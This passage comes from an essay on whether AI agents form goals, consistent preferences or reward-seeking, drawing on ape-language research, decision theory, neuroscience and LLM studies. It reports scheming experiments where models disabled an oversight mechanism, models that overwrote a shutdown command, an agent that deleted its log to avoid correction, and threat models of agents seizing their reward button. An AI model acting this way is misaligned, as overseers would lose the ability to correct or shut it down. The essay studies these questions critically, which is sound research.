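or from −0.4 to 0.8. The range includes zero, so we can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that both match everything the AI saw in training. On one, treatment 1 would cure 80% of patients at the clinic and treatment 0 would cure 20%. On the other, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%.

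The same calculation also shows when prediction is possible. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the whole range would lie above zero and the AI would have to choose treatment 1. Observing the AI in several settings also narrows the range. If the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, and nobody knows how, its past behaviour does not rule out any future choice.

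These limits assume that the observer knows the AI's goal. Suppose instead that the AI has its own idea of health, which matches the medical test in at least 90% of cases where the test result is healthy. The guaranteed range then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the intended one, the range runs from −1 to 1, and the AI's behaviour in training is no guide.

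### Lessons from talking to chimpanzees

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned over 1,000 signs. By 1978 many researchers thought apes were close to mastering language.

The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped so too, until he analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange, with little or no grammar. Terrace suggested that Nim had simply learned that making lots of signs brought treats sooner. After he published, funding for the field collapsed.

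In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, has weaknesses similar to those of research on apes. They say that ape researchers were caught up in an exciting idea, grew attached to their animals, relied on striking anecdotes and never stated what a more mundane explanation would predict. In one scheming experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else and that they could disable an oversight mechanism. The models sometimes disabled it. One mundane explanation is that they were following an emphatic instruction.

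Other results are harder to explain that way. In another experiment, researchers asked models to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. They may have wanted to keep running, or training may have given them a habit of finishing tasks. To find out, researchers could repeat the experiment when the task was already finished, or when shutting down was the only way to finish it.

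Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously. They note that reinforcement learning often produces unintended behaviour when the reward is badly specified, that human writing contains many schemes a model could copy, and that AI agents already set themselves subgoals nobody requested. Their review covers experiments up to mid-2025, so it cannot establish what later models do. The comparison between the two fields is also limited, because overlooking a scheming AI could do far more harm than overestimating Nim, which wasted time and money.

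### The case for talking about goals

Terrace denied that Nim was using grammar, but he still attributed goals to Nim, explaining the signs by saying that Nim wanted treats. That explanation also predicts that Nim would have signed for oranges less after eating his fill of them, and would have switched to a different gesture if it had begun to bring them faster.

Attributing goals to a system is most useful for predicting what it will do in new situations. A weak chess player can't foresee AlphaZero's moves, but can confidently predict that it will win, even from a position that has never occurred. A list of its past moves would not be enough to predict this. Likewise, if the AI agent that deleted its log did so to avoid correction, we can expect it to look for another way to avoid it once its owners block the delete command. Experimenters have begun to test language models in this way, and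 evidence from inside a network may help distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour.

Buyers also want systems that we can describe in terms of goals. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn instead of just a destination. Ngo expected this pressure to grow as people used AI for broader tasks, because an AI is more useful if it can reach a goal in ways its developers never trained it to use. A commenter on the 2026 argument against treating agency as a natural kind made the same point, warning that somebody will try to build an AI that runs a company whether or not safety researchers like the idea. The author replied that companies themselves depend on vague missions, social norms and checks on power, so profit need not push AI towards single-minded pursuit of one goal.

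Economic pressure is a good reason to expect that future AI agents can be described as having goals. It is a weaker reason to expect that those goals will be the ones the buyer asked for, because an agent with a different goal may pass the same tests.

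## Do people and machines act on consistent preferences?

A system with goals may pursue them erratically, or rank outcomes differently depending on the wording of the question. The ideal-agent view predicts that such inconsistencies will shrink as systems become more capable, until their choices fit one ranking of outcomes. Researchers can test this prediction in people, who are far more capable than other animals, and in language models of increasing size.

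### Two choices that no utility function fits

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that most people make inconsistently. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), gave 72 people a version of this pair. Each person chose between A and B, and separately between C and D. The choices were hypothetical, and the prizes were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month.

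| Option | What it offers | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| B | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| C | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| D | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |

Either majority choice is reasonable by itself. B avoids a small risk of ending up with nothing, and C gives up one percentage point of probability for a bigger prize. But 61% of the respondents chose both B and C, and no utility function fits that combination. Set the utility of nothing at zero, which is allowed because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Choosing B over A then implies

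$$u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)+0.66\,u(2400),\quad\text{so}\quad 0.34\,u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500).$$

Choosing C over D implies

$$0.33\,u(2500)>0.34\,u(2400),$$

which is the exact opposite. The contradiction holds however much or little someone cares about the extra 100 pounds, so caution cannot explain it.

The respondents violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. In both problems, the choice has a 34% chance of mattering. If it matters, B and D pay 2,400, while A and C pay 2,500 in 33 cases out of 34. In the other 66% of cases, everyone gets 2,400 in the first problem and nothing in the second, whatever they chose. The axiom requires people to ignore those cases because their choice can't affect the outcome.

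Kahneman and Tversky explained the pattern by proposing that people give extra weight to certainty. In their theory, people multiply the value of each prize by a decision weight, which is usually lower than its probability. As an invented example, suppose the weights for 33%, 34% and 66% are 0.30, 0.305 and 0.60, and each pound is worth the same. A then scores 0.30 × 2,500 + 0.60 × 2,400 = 2,190, less than B's 2,400, while C scores 750 and D scores 732. A theorist of bounded rationality might add that a certain prize saves people the effort of thinking about odds.

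One could also defend the majority's choices by saying that getting nothing feels worse after turning down a certain 2,400. A utility function that treats getting nothing in that case as a separate outcome fits all the choices, but inventing outcomes after a prediction fails is no better than inventing costs.

Someone who always picks B and C has inconsistent preferences, but their behaviour is completely predictable. They could also still rank all four options in a single order, so they need not go round in circles like the victim of a money pump. "Consistent" can therefore mean that a system's choices fit one utility function, or only that it makes the same choices each time. Studies of language models have measured both kinds of consistency, with apparently opposite results.

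### Does the brain compute values?

Many neuroscientists think that the brain assigns every option a value in a "common currency" and picks the option with the highest value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* gives the usual argument that internally consistent choices require a single scale of value, so we should expect to find one in the nervous system. But this doesn't follow, because an agent's choices can fit a utility function that it doesn't store, as the example of the two foragers showed. People's choices also aren't consistent enough to need this explanation.

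The better argument comes from recordings of single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported on such recordings in monkeys choosing between juices in varying amounts. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes the three groups of cells that such experiments identified. Offer value cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen juice cells respond to the type of juice the monkey picks, and chosen value cells respond to the value of the option it picks. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a chosen value cell should fire equally whichever it picks, even though the two differ in taste and volume.

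Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain does not, by default, represent value on a single numerical scale (a "common currency") and choose by comparing the numbers. It might instead use simple rules, such as comparing options on one feature at a time, or learn directly which action to take. For example, a forager that found good food after turning left would become more likely to turn left again, without predicting how good the next meal would be.

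Both sides accept that the cells' activity rises and falls with value. Supporters of the common currency think the brain uses this activity to compare options. Sceptics consider it much weaker evidence, because the experimenter infers the value from the monkey's choices, and the same activity could come from anything else that goes with a better offer, such as the amount of juice, its taste or how closely the monkey attends to it.

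The taste and amount of juice do not fully explain how orbitofrontal cells respond. In a *Correction* to their own paper, McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) pointed to the best evidence against their earlier suggestion that features of the juices might explain these responses. The relative value of two juices to the monkey varied from session to session, and the relative steepness of the cells' responses to them varied with it. The responses of a cell that tracked only taste or volume would not be expected to change in this way. Weighting those features by how much the monkey liked them would come close to computing value. Similarly, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* cites findings that orbitofrontal cells respond less to an odour once the animal has drunk its fill of the juice paired with it.

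But the scale changes with context. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that offer value cells adjust to the range of values available. Suppose a cell fires at most 20 times a second. Each drop adds five spikes a second when the largest offer is four drops, but only 2.5 when the largest is eight. A circuit that compared raw firing rates would then treat each drop as half as valuable. The monkeys' preferences did not shift when the range changed, so if the cells' firing is used to compare offers, another part of the circuit must correct for the adjustment.

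Experiments that switch cells off to find out what they do have given conflicting results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the same three groups of cells in mice. When they inactivated the lateral part of the region, the mice chose more variably and the relative value of the juices changed erratically. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from inactivating the medial part. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, other brain regions also carry value signals, and interfering with them affects decisions too. Even the clear result in mice shows only that choice depends on the region, because inactivating a region that stored which action to take would also disrupt choice.

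*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that in human brain scans, activity in part of the same region tracks the rate at which someone trades money for a look at an attractive face, though the paper doubts that there is a common currency. The recordings make it likely that the brain represents something close to value in at least some tasks. They don't show that it uses one scale for everything, and even a brain that did could weight certainty the way Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people aren't capable enough for their argument to apply, but then human behaviour would be no evidence for the argument.

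### Twenty-three models and a pet parrot

Comparing language models of different sizes tests more directly whether consistency grows with capability. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answer A or B. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often each model picked each outcome.

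They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. Their model gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The chance of picking $x$ over $y$ should then be

$$\Phi(t),\quad\text{with}\quad t=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below $t$. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

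The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also used probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity but, as with the monkeys' brain cells, a network may contain information that it doesn't use to choose.

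These results support only part of the ideal-agent view. A model with a low average error on gambles could still have a preference for certainty, which would show up only in pairs of choices like those of Kahneman and Tversky. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o discounts future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. For example, if it divided an amount by $1+0.1n$ for a delay of $n$ months, it would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, which would be worth only $682 to it. But it would choose $1,500 in six years over $1,000 in five, since these would be worth $183 and $143. After five years, it would face the first choice again and want to switch to the $1,000. Hyperbolic discounting is a standard example of preferences that conflict over time, but Mazeika and colleagues did not observe such a reversal because they asked only about delays from the present.

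### How much of the preference is in the question?

A model that always answers A, whichever outcome comes first, appears in the data to have no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference, as when a person who doesn't care always picks the first option. But the wording of the question can also produce this pattern. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that a prompt which favours the first of two names is likely to favour the first of two cities as well. Making outcome B slightly better, as with Thornley's extra dollar, would help test for indifference. A model that still answered A would have either a strong bias or a preferential gap.

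Averaging over both orders doesn't correct for differences in how a model interprets the question. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. One critic pointed out that their question didn't say what would happen to the people in the other option, so a model might think it was being asked which piece of news would be more welcome. When the critic reran the question with its original wording, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American ones. When each option also stated who would die, the figure fell to 1.7, though the ranking of nationalities stayed the same. The study's first author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. He added that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

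*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) helps to explain why a good fit is less surprising than it looks. A language model computes a score $z$ for each possible next token. If it may answer only A or B, then

$$P(\mathrm{A})=\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}},$$

which economists would recognise as a standard model of noisy utility maximisation. Any single answer fits it automatically. Whether the model has preferences depends on whether an outcome keeps its score when the wording, the labels or the alternatives change. The models in this study largely passed six tests of rationality, including transitivity, but failed some tests of this kind of invariance. None of the six was the independence axiom. The researchers also trained a chosen attitude to risk into a model and recovered it from choices the model had not seen in training, so developers can evidently instil some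 consistency deliberately.

Answers to moral questions can be even more sensitive to wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that rewording questions about sacrificing one person to save several changed the models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points.

### Do models act on the preferences they state?

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 leading models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The link between capability and coherence still held, which is the best evidence so far that Mazeika and colleagues' result does not depend on asking hypothetical questions. But when the models acted more freely as agents, their behaviour diverged, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that larger models' stated preferences became more alike. *AI Revealed Preferences* also cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in models' choices.

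*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. It kept a writing task the same and changed only whether success would bring about something the model had ranked high or low. Judges scored the writing without knowing which outcome was at stake. The paper's subtitle calls the result a "utility-behavior gap". Earlier work it cites found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

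A model might also fail to act on a preference it has. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents moving around simple grid worlds. The agents often represented the state of the grid and the value of their actions more reliably than their behaviour suggested. An agent that performs poorly may therefore still care about the result.

### Systematic and random errors

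Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach consistency through mistakes. They ask whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or differently each time, like a person who is a "hot mess". They divide error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

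Suppose an agent attempts the same coding task many times, and each attempt scores 1 if the code passes a test and 0 if it fails.

| How often it passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning and on programming tasks that took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as many were correct.

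Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

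*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by a LessWrong writer called RobertM, objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a superb model whose few errors vary counts as very incoherent. The table shows how serious this is. On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves from 50% to 90% also becomes more "incoherent". (Across many tests it can fall, if the remaining failures are ones the agent makes every time.)

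RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger. One of the researchers replied, in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that two of three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherent errors. But those two were the small networks and a survey of people's opinions. Results were mixed in the third, which tested real language models. The researchers accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of their safety claims went too far, and they revised their account.

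The finding about length is more robust, though its cause is unclear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two answers to a question, while a longer chain can support more, in which case the variety would come from the questions rather than a weakness in the models. Either way, someone who relies on long reasoning should expect more varied mistakes. It doesn't follow that a powerful AI will lack steady goals of its own, because an AI with such goals could answer science questions correctly. Hägele and colleagues add that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink.

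Hägele and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who combined repeated answers before looking for a ranking. Averaging removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. A model can thus have orderly preferences on average and still act unpredictably on a particular occasion. An agent that deletes files may do damage with a single unpredictable action.

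### Are more intelligent people more consistent?

Kahneman and Tversky's respondents were students and university staff, and most of them violated the independence axiom. A good education evidently doesn't remove the preference for certainty, though this comparison doesn't measure smaller differences between people.

In a survey that Hägele and colleagues report, one group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how incoherent they seemed. The more intelligent ones seemed more incoherent. These are impressions, and having a wider range of goals can make something seem incoherent. A commenter on RobertM's critique agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had ten employees, although it is far more capable. Another suggested that people may judge something coherent because it has one simple goal, or because its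 parts don't work against each other, and only the second reason concerns whether it wastes effort.

The human evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that intelligence brings consistency, but it isn't reassuring either. A much more intelligent agent could waste some effort on conflicting aims and still overpower a less intelligent one. People can manage well enough with the preferences in the Allais problem, but training may penalise inconsistency more than ordinary life does, because developers are training agents to complete ever longer tasks.

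### A test in long-running actions

To settle whether capable agents approach a single ranking of outcomes, researchers need to observe the trade-offs agents make over long tasks where their choices have consequences. Suppose an agent runs a company's servers for a month. In the first week it pays $40 to cut the risk of losing an archive from 1% to zero, so the archive is worth at least $4,000 to it. In the third week it refuses to pay $30 to cut the risk to the same archive from 34% to 33%, so the archive is worth at most $3,000 to it. If neither the archive nor the budget has changed, the agent has shown the same preference for certainty that people do.

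Researchers could infer such prices from the agent's early decisions and use them to predict its later ones. They would repeat the month many times with differently worded instructions, then do the same with more capable models. The ideal-agent view predicts that more capable models' prices will agree more closely across weeks, wordings and repetitions. Shard theory and the persona account would fit better if the prices were steady within one kind of situation but differed between situations. If the prices varied widely even when nothing changed, that would support Hägele and colleagues' expectation of accidents. The most worrying result would be an agent that consistently paid to protect something without being asked to, such as its own access to the servers.

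## Do learning agents come to want their reward?

An AI agent that learned from reward might consistently give up other things to protect the source of that reward. If it wants the reward itself and is capable enough, it has reason to take control of whatever computes the reward and to stop anyone from switching it off. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through wires. Or the agent might want whatever its rewards happened to reinforce and have no interest in the reward itself. The danger then is that it has learned to want something its developers did not intend.

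### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that RL agents are unlikely to care mainly about reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. As with the child and the lollipop, each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as grabbing a piece of rubbish when one comes into view. The robot comes to care about rubbish because it was attending to the rubbish and not to the button. Once it is clever enough to understand the button, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care more about the button and less about rubbish, so it leaves the button alone, for the same reason that the theorem-proving AI resisted retraining.

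People often object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot only ever succeeded in rooms with blue walls, the same argument would imply that it seeks blue walls. He also rejects an appeal to convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Under the conditions these theorems assume, a person would cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. Real agents don't meet those conditions, because a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

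Turner quotes Quintin Pope's point that even a robot that cares only about rubbish might seize the reward button, to stop people from changing its goals. Turner's argument therefore removes only one of the motives for taking over the reward.

The reply about blue walls is also weaker when training is varied, because walls change colour from task to task but every task has a reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if the network rarely reasons about reward at first. To see roughly why, suppose a network reasons about reward in 0.1% of its attempts at every task and otherwise uses a method specific to that task, and each success strengthens the method used by the same amount. Over 1,000 tasks, reasoning about reward is strengthened about as much as any one of the specific methods. Over 10,000 tasks,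 it is strengthened ten times as much.

What a network tries at the start therefore matters a lot. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model happens to explore early can determine what it finally learns. Unlike Turner's robot, which began training with no information about reward, a language model has been trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its first RL task. Turner now thinks this makes reward-seeking more likely than he believed in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce it spontaneously.

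### Agents that plan around a button

Turner was mostly writing about model-free training. Byrnes is more concerned with agents that, like people, plan using a model of the world. His *Reward button alignment* (2025) explains how developers could make such an agent want a button pressed. They let it watch someone press the button, then immediately give it reward. A few repetitions should be enough, just as a person may want an addictive drug again after a few doses. The developers can then promise to press the button if the agent earns them a million dollars. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, because a sufficiently powerful agent could take the button or force people to press it, and might kill anyone who could interfere.

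Byrnes thinks that he and Turner are both right, since Turner denies that every agent will want the button pressed and Byrnes claims only that developers could build one that does. He adds that wanting the button pressed, like wanting to eat when hungry, is different from wanting reward. The distinction is sound, but it does little to reduce the danger here, because an agent that wants the button pressed has as much reason to seize it as one that wants the reward. It matters for safety how close an agent's goal is to the machinery that supplies its reward, and a high test score is much closer than clean streets are.

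Another critic argues that even model-free training can produce an agent that pursues reward. Suppose two networks learn to choose between two levers, and at the end of training only the left one gives a reward. Researchers then stop training and move the reward to the right lever. A network with no memory keeps choosing left. But if a network received a record of its past rewards, and the reward sometimes switched levers during its training, it could learn to detect a switch. After perhaps five failures on the left, it would choose the right lever without any change to its connections. This shows that a network can learn to follow reward, but not that it would choose reward over other goals, because the task gave it no other goals.

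*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes people from agents whose training has a cut-off. After the cut-off, reward no longer changes the goals such an agent acts on, whereas people keep learning from feedback as they pursue goals. A reader suggests to Byrnes that his agent might come to want other red buttons too. Byrnes replies that, because the agent keeps learning, it would press one, get no reward and soon lose interest. A continual learner's wants should therefore stay closer to its actual sources of reward than the wants of an agent that has stopped learning.

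### Dopamine and the prediction error

Brains learn from reward and also plan, so they can show whether such a system comes to want its own learning signal. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine cells signal the reward prediction error:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

This is the error that corrected the model-free forager's stored values. Here $r_t$ is the reward received, and $V$ is the value of the situation before the reward ($s_t$) and after it ($s_{t+1}$). Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. The animal cannot predict when the light will come on, so the value before the light is always 0. If future rewards are not discounted and each update changes the light's value by a fifth of the error, learning proceeds as follows.

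| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Tenth | 0.87 | +0.87 | +0.13 |
| After long training | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| After long training, but no juice comes | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Schultz's recordings from monkeys showed this pattern. Before learning, the cells fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After learning, they fired at the signal that predicted it and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice did not arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

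In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed that dopamine activity can cause learning. The researchers taught rats that a sound predicted sugar water, then added a light to the sound. Rats normally learn little about the light, an effect called blocking, because the sound already predicts the sugar water and leaves no error to learn from. But when they activated the rats' dopamine cells as the sugar water arrived, the rats learned about the light too.

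On this account, a dopamine burst is like the update that follows a press of the robot's button, because it changes what the animal will do in future. The animal need not seek the burst itself. Animals eat completely predictable meals, for example, even though those meals produce no prediction error.

Neuroscientists still dispute whether dopamine signals a prediction error. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine helps an animal look back from an important event to find its likely causes, and reported results in mice that they thought a prediction error could not explain. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues argued that dopamine sets how quickly mice learn from their actions and does not supply the error itself. Dopamine cells also respond to novelty and movement, and different cells may have different functions. Turner's argument could hold under either alternative,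 since both give dopamine a role in learning. But anyone who treats dopamine as the brain's version of a programmer's reward signal has to show which account is right.

### Wanting without liking

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to deliver a brief current. When the electrodes were in certain places, the rats pressed repeatedly, and Olds later recorded rats pressing thousands of times an hour. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy found that some rats neglected food to the point of starvation when they had to choose between food and stimulation. These rats are clear evidence that an animal can give up what it needs for direct stimulation of its brain.

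Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found reasons to doubt the common conclusion that the current gave the rats intense pleasure. They studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats would not seek food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when sugar touched their tongues. In other experiments, extra dopamine made rats work harder for sugar without increasing these signs of enjoyment. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine mainly produces "wanting", which draws an animal towards something, and that other brain systems produce "liking", the pleasure of having it. Facial reactions are an indirect measure of pleasure, but the experiments do show that dopamine can change how hard a rat works for food without a matching change in its reactions to the taste.

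In a 2013 study, Berridge and a different Robinson, Mike Robinson, taught rats to expect a squirt of disgustingly salty water when a lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. They then used drugs to deprive the rats of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the salty water. A learner that had only a stored value for the lever would have stayed away until it tasted the water again. The rats' wanting evidently depended on their current need as well as on their past rewards.

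So a "reward-seeking" animal might be seeking at least three different things: the food or the lever, the pleasure that follows, or the brain signal that drives learning. Turner concedes that pleasure matters to people. He thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry. But pleasure isn't the learning signal, and an AI might have a learning signal without any pleasure.

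### What addiction shows, and what avoiding it shows

Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly. In 2004 David Redish pointed out that, in a learner that relies on prediction errors, this would stop the error from shrinking to zero, as it does with juice when the light's value approaches 1. Suppose a drug keeps the error at 0.5 or more, however well the animal predicts it. With the learning rate used above, the value of a drug cue would then rise by at least 0.1 with every dose, without limit. This would explain how a craving could keep growing after the pleasure had faded, which Berridge and Robinson's distinction would also lead us to expect.

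Under Redish's model, cocaine should prevent blocking because even a predicted dose produces an error. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that blocking still occurred. So the simple version of the model is probably wrong, though drugs might still distort learning in a less extreme way.

Direct access to the reward system doesn't always outweigh other rewards. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and sweetened water, and 94% preferred the water. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about 5% became addicted again in their first year at home. Heroin was harder to get at home, but the change of surroundings probably mattered too. Shard theory would predict that a want formed in one setting is weaker in another.

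Many people also refuse to try addictive drugs because they can foresee what the drugs would do to them. Turner regards this as the human version of the robot that leaves its button alone. People learn to care about dogs or friends and don't want to become someone who cares only about a drug. Byrnes attributes the wish to stop taking a drug to competing innate drives, which would include approval reward. His button plan would switch off the agent's other drives, so the agent would lack this protection.

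Addiction therefore supports part of each view. It shows that a few experiences of direct reward can create a powerful want, as Byrnes says. But it gives little reason to think that an agent will seek such experiences before it has had one. People with an addiction also usually want the drug. Most have no interest in their dopamine cells themselves, and many were addicted before they had heard of dopamine.

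### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known machine example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran skilfully to the end of the level and often missed the coin. It missed the coin much less often if they had placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

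The result is a real example of what happened to the imagined maze agent that sought red objects. It also fits Turner's claim that training can reinforce whatever accompanies reward. But it cannot show that agents prefer such things to reward itself, because this agent saw only the game screen and could not represent the reward signal, let alone interfere with it. The agent was also much simpler than current language models, which can read about how developers will score them.

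### Have language models got dopamine neurons?

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) claim to have found "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" inside language models. They define a neuron as one of the thousands of numbers that represent the text at a given layer of the network. To find value neurons, they trained a probe to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then discarded the inputs that the probe weighted least. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1% of its inputs, and they called the remaining ones value neurons.

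These neurons predict success only moderately well before the model starts to answer. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, a probe using these neurons ranked them correctly about 67% of the time, averaged across four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Question length alone was right 62% of the time, and for one model it did better than the neurons on both sets. By the end of an answer, the probe's accuracy on this ranking was mostly above 80%.

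When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero, a model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried. Removing the same number of neurons at random left it at 74.6%. Removing value neurons barely changed the model's ability to recall facts. In the abstract, the researchers present these interventions as causal evidence that the neurons encode reward-related information, but in the body of the paper they call them preliminary. They note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity, which could matter for other reasons. Removing neurons that helped with any long calculation would also affect maths more than recall, even if those neurons had nothing to do with reward.

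To find dopamine neurons, the researchers divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer many times from the end of each paragraph. If 30% of the attempts succeeded before a paragraph and 80% after it, the paragraph's prediction error was about +0.5. A small group of neurons tracked these changes. One neuron they plotted peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. When the researchers generated four candidates for each next step and used the neurons to pick one, average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random.

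The neurons may therefore be useful for judging a model's reasoning, but "confidence neurons" and "progress neurons" would be better names, because the current ones imply more than the experiments showed. "Value" here means the chance that an answer is correct. A network can represent its chance of success without pursuing success, just as a student can know she is likely to fail an exam without caring about the result. Dopamine also changes what an animal learns and how hard it works for things, but the model's connections don't change while it answers, and nobody tested whether raising the activity of these neurons made it pursue anything more strongly.

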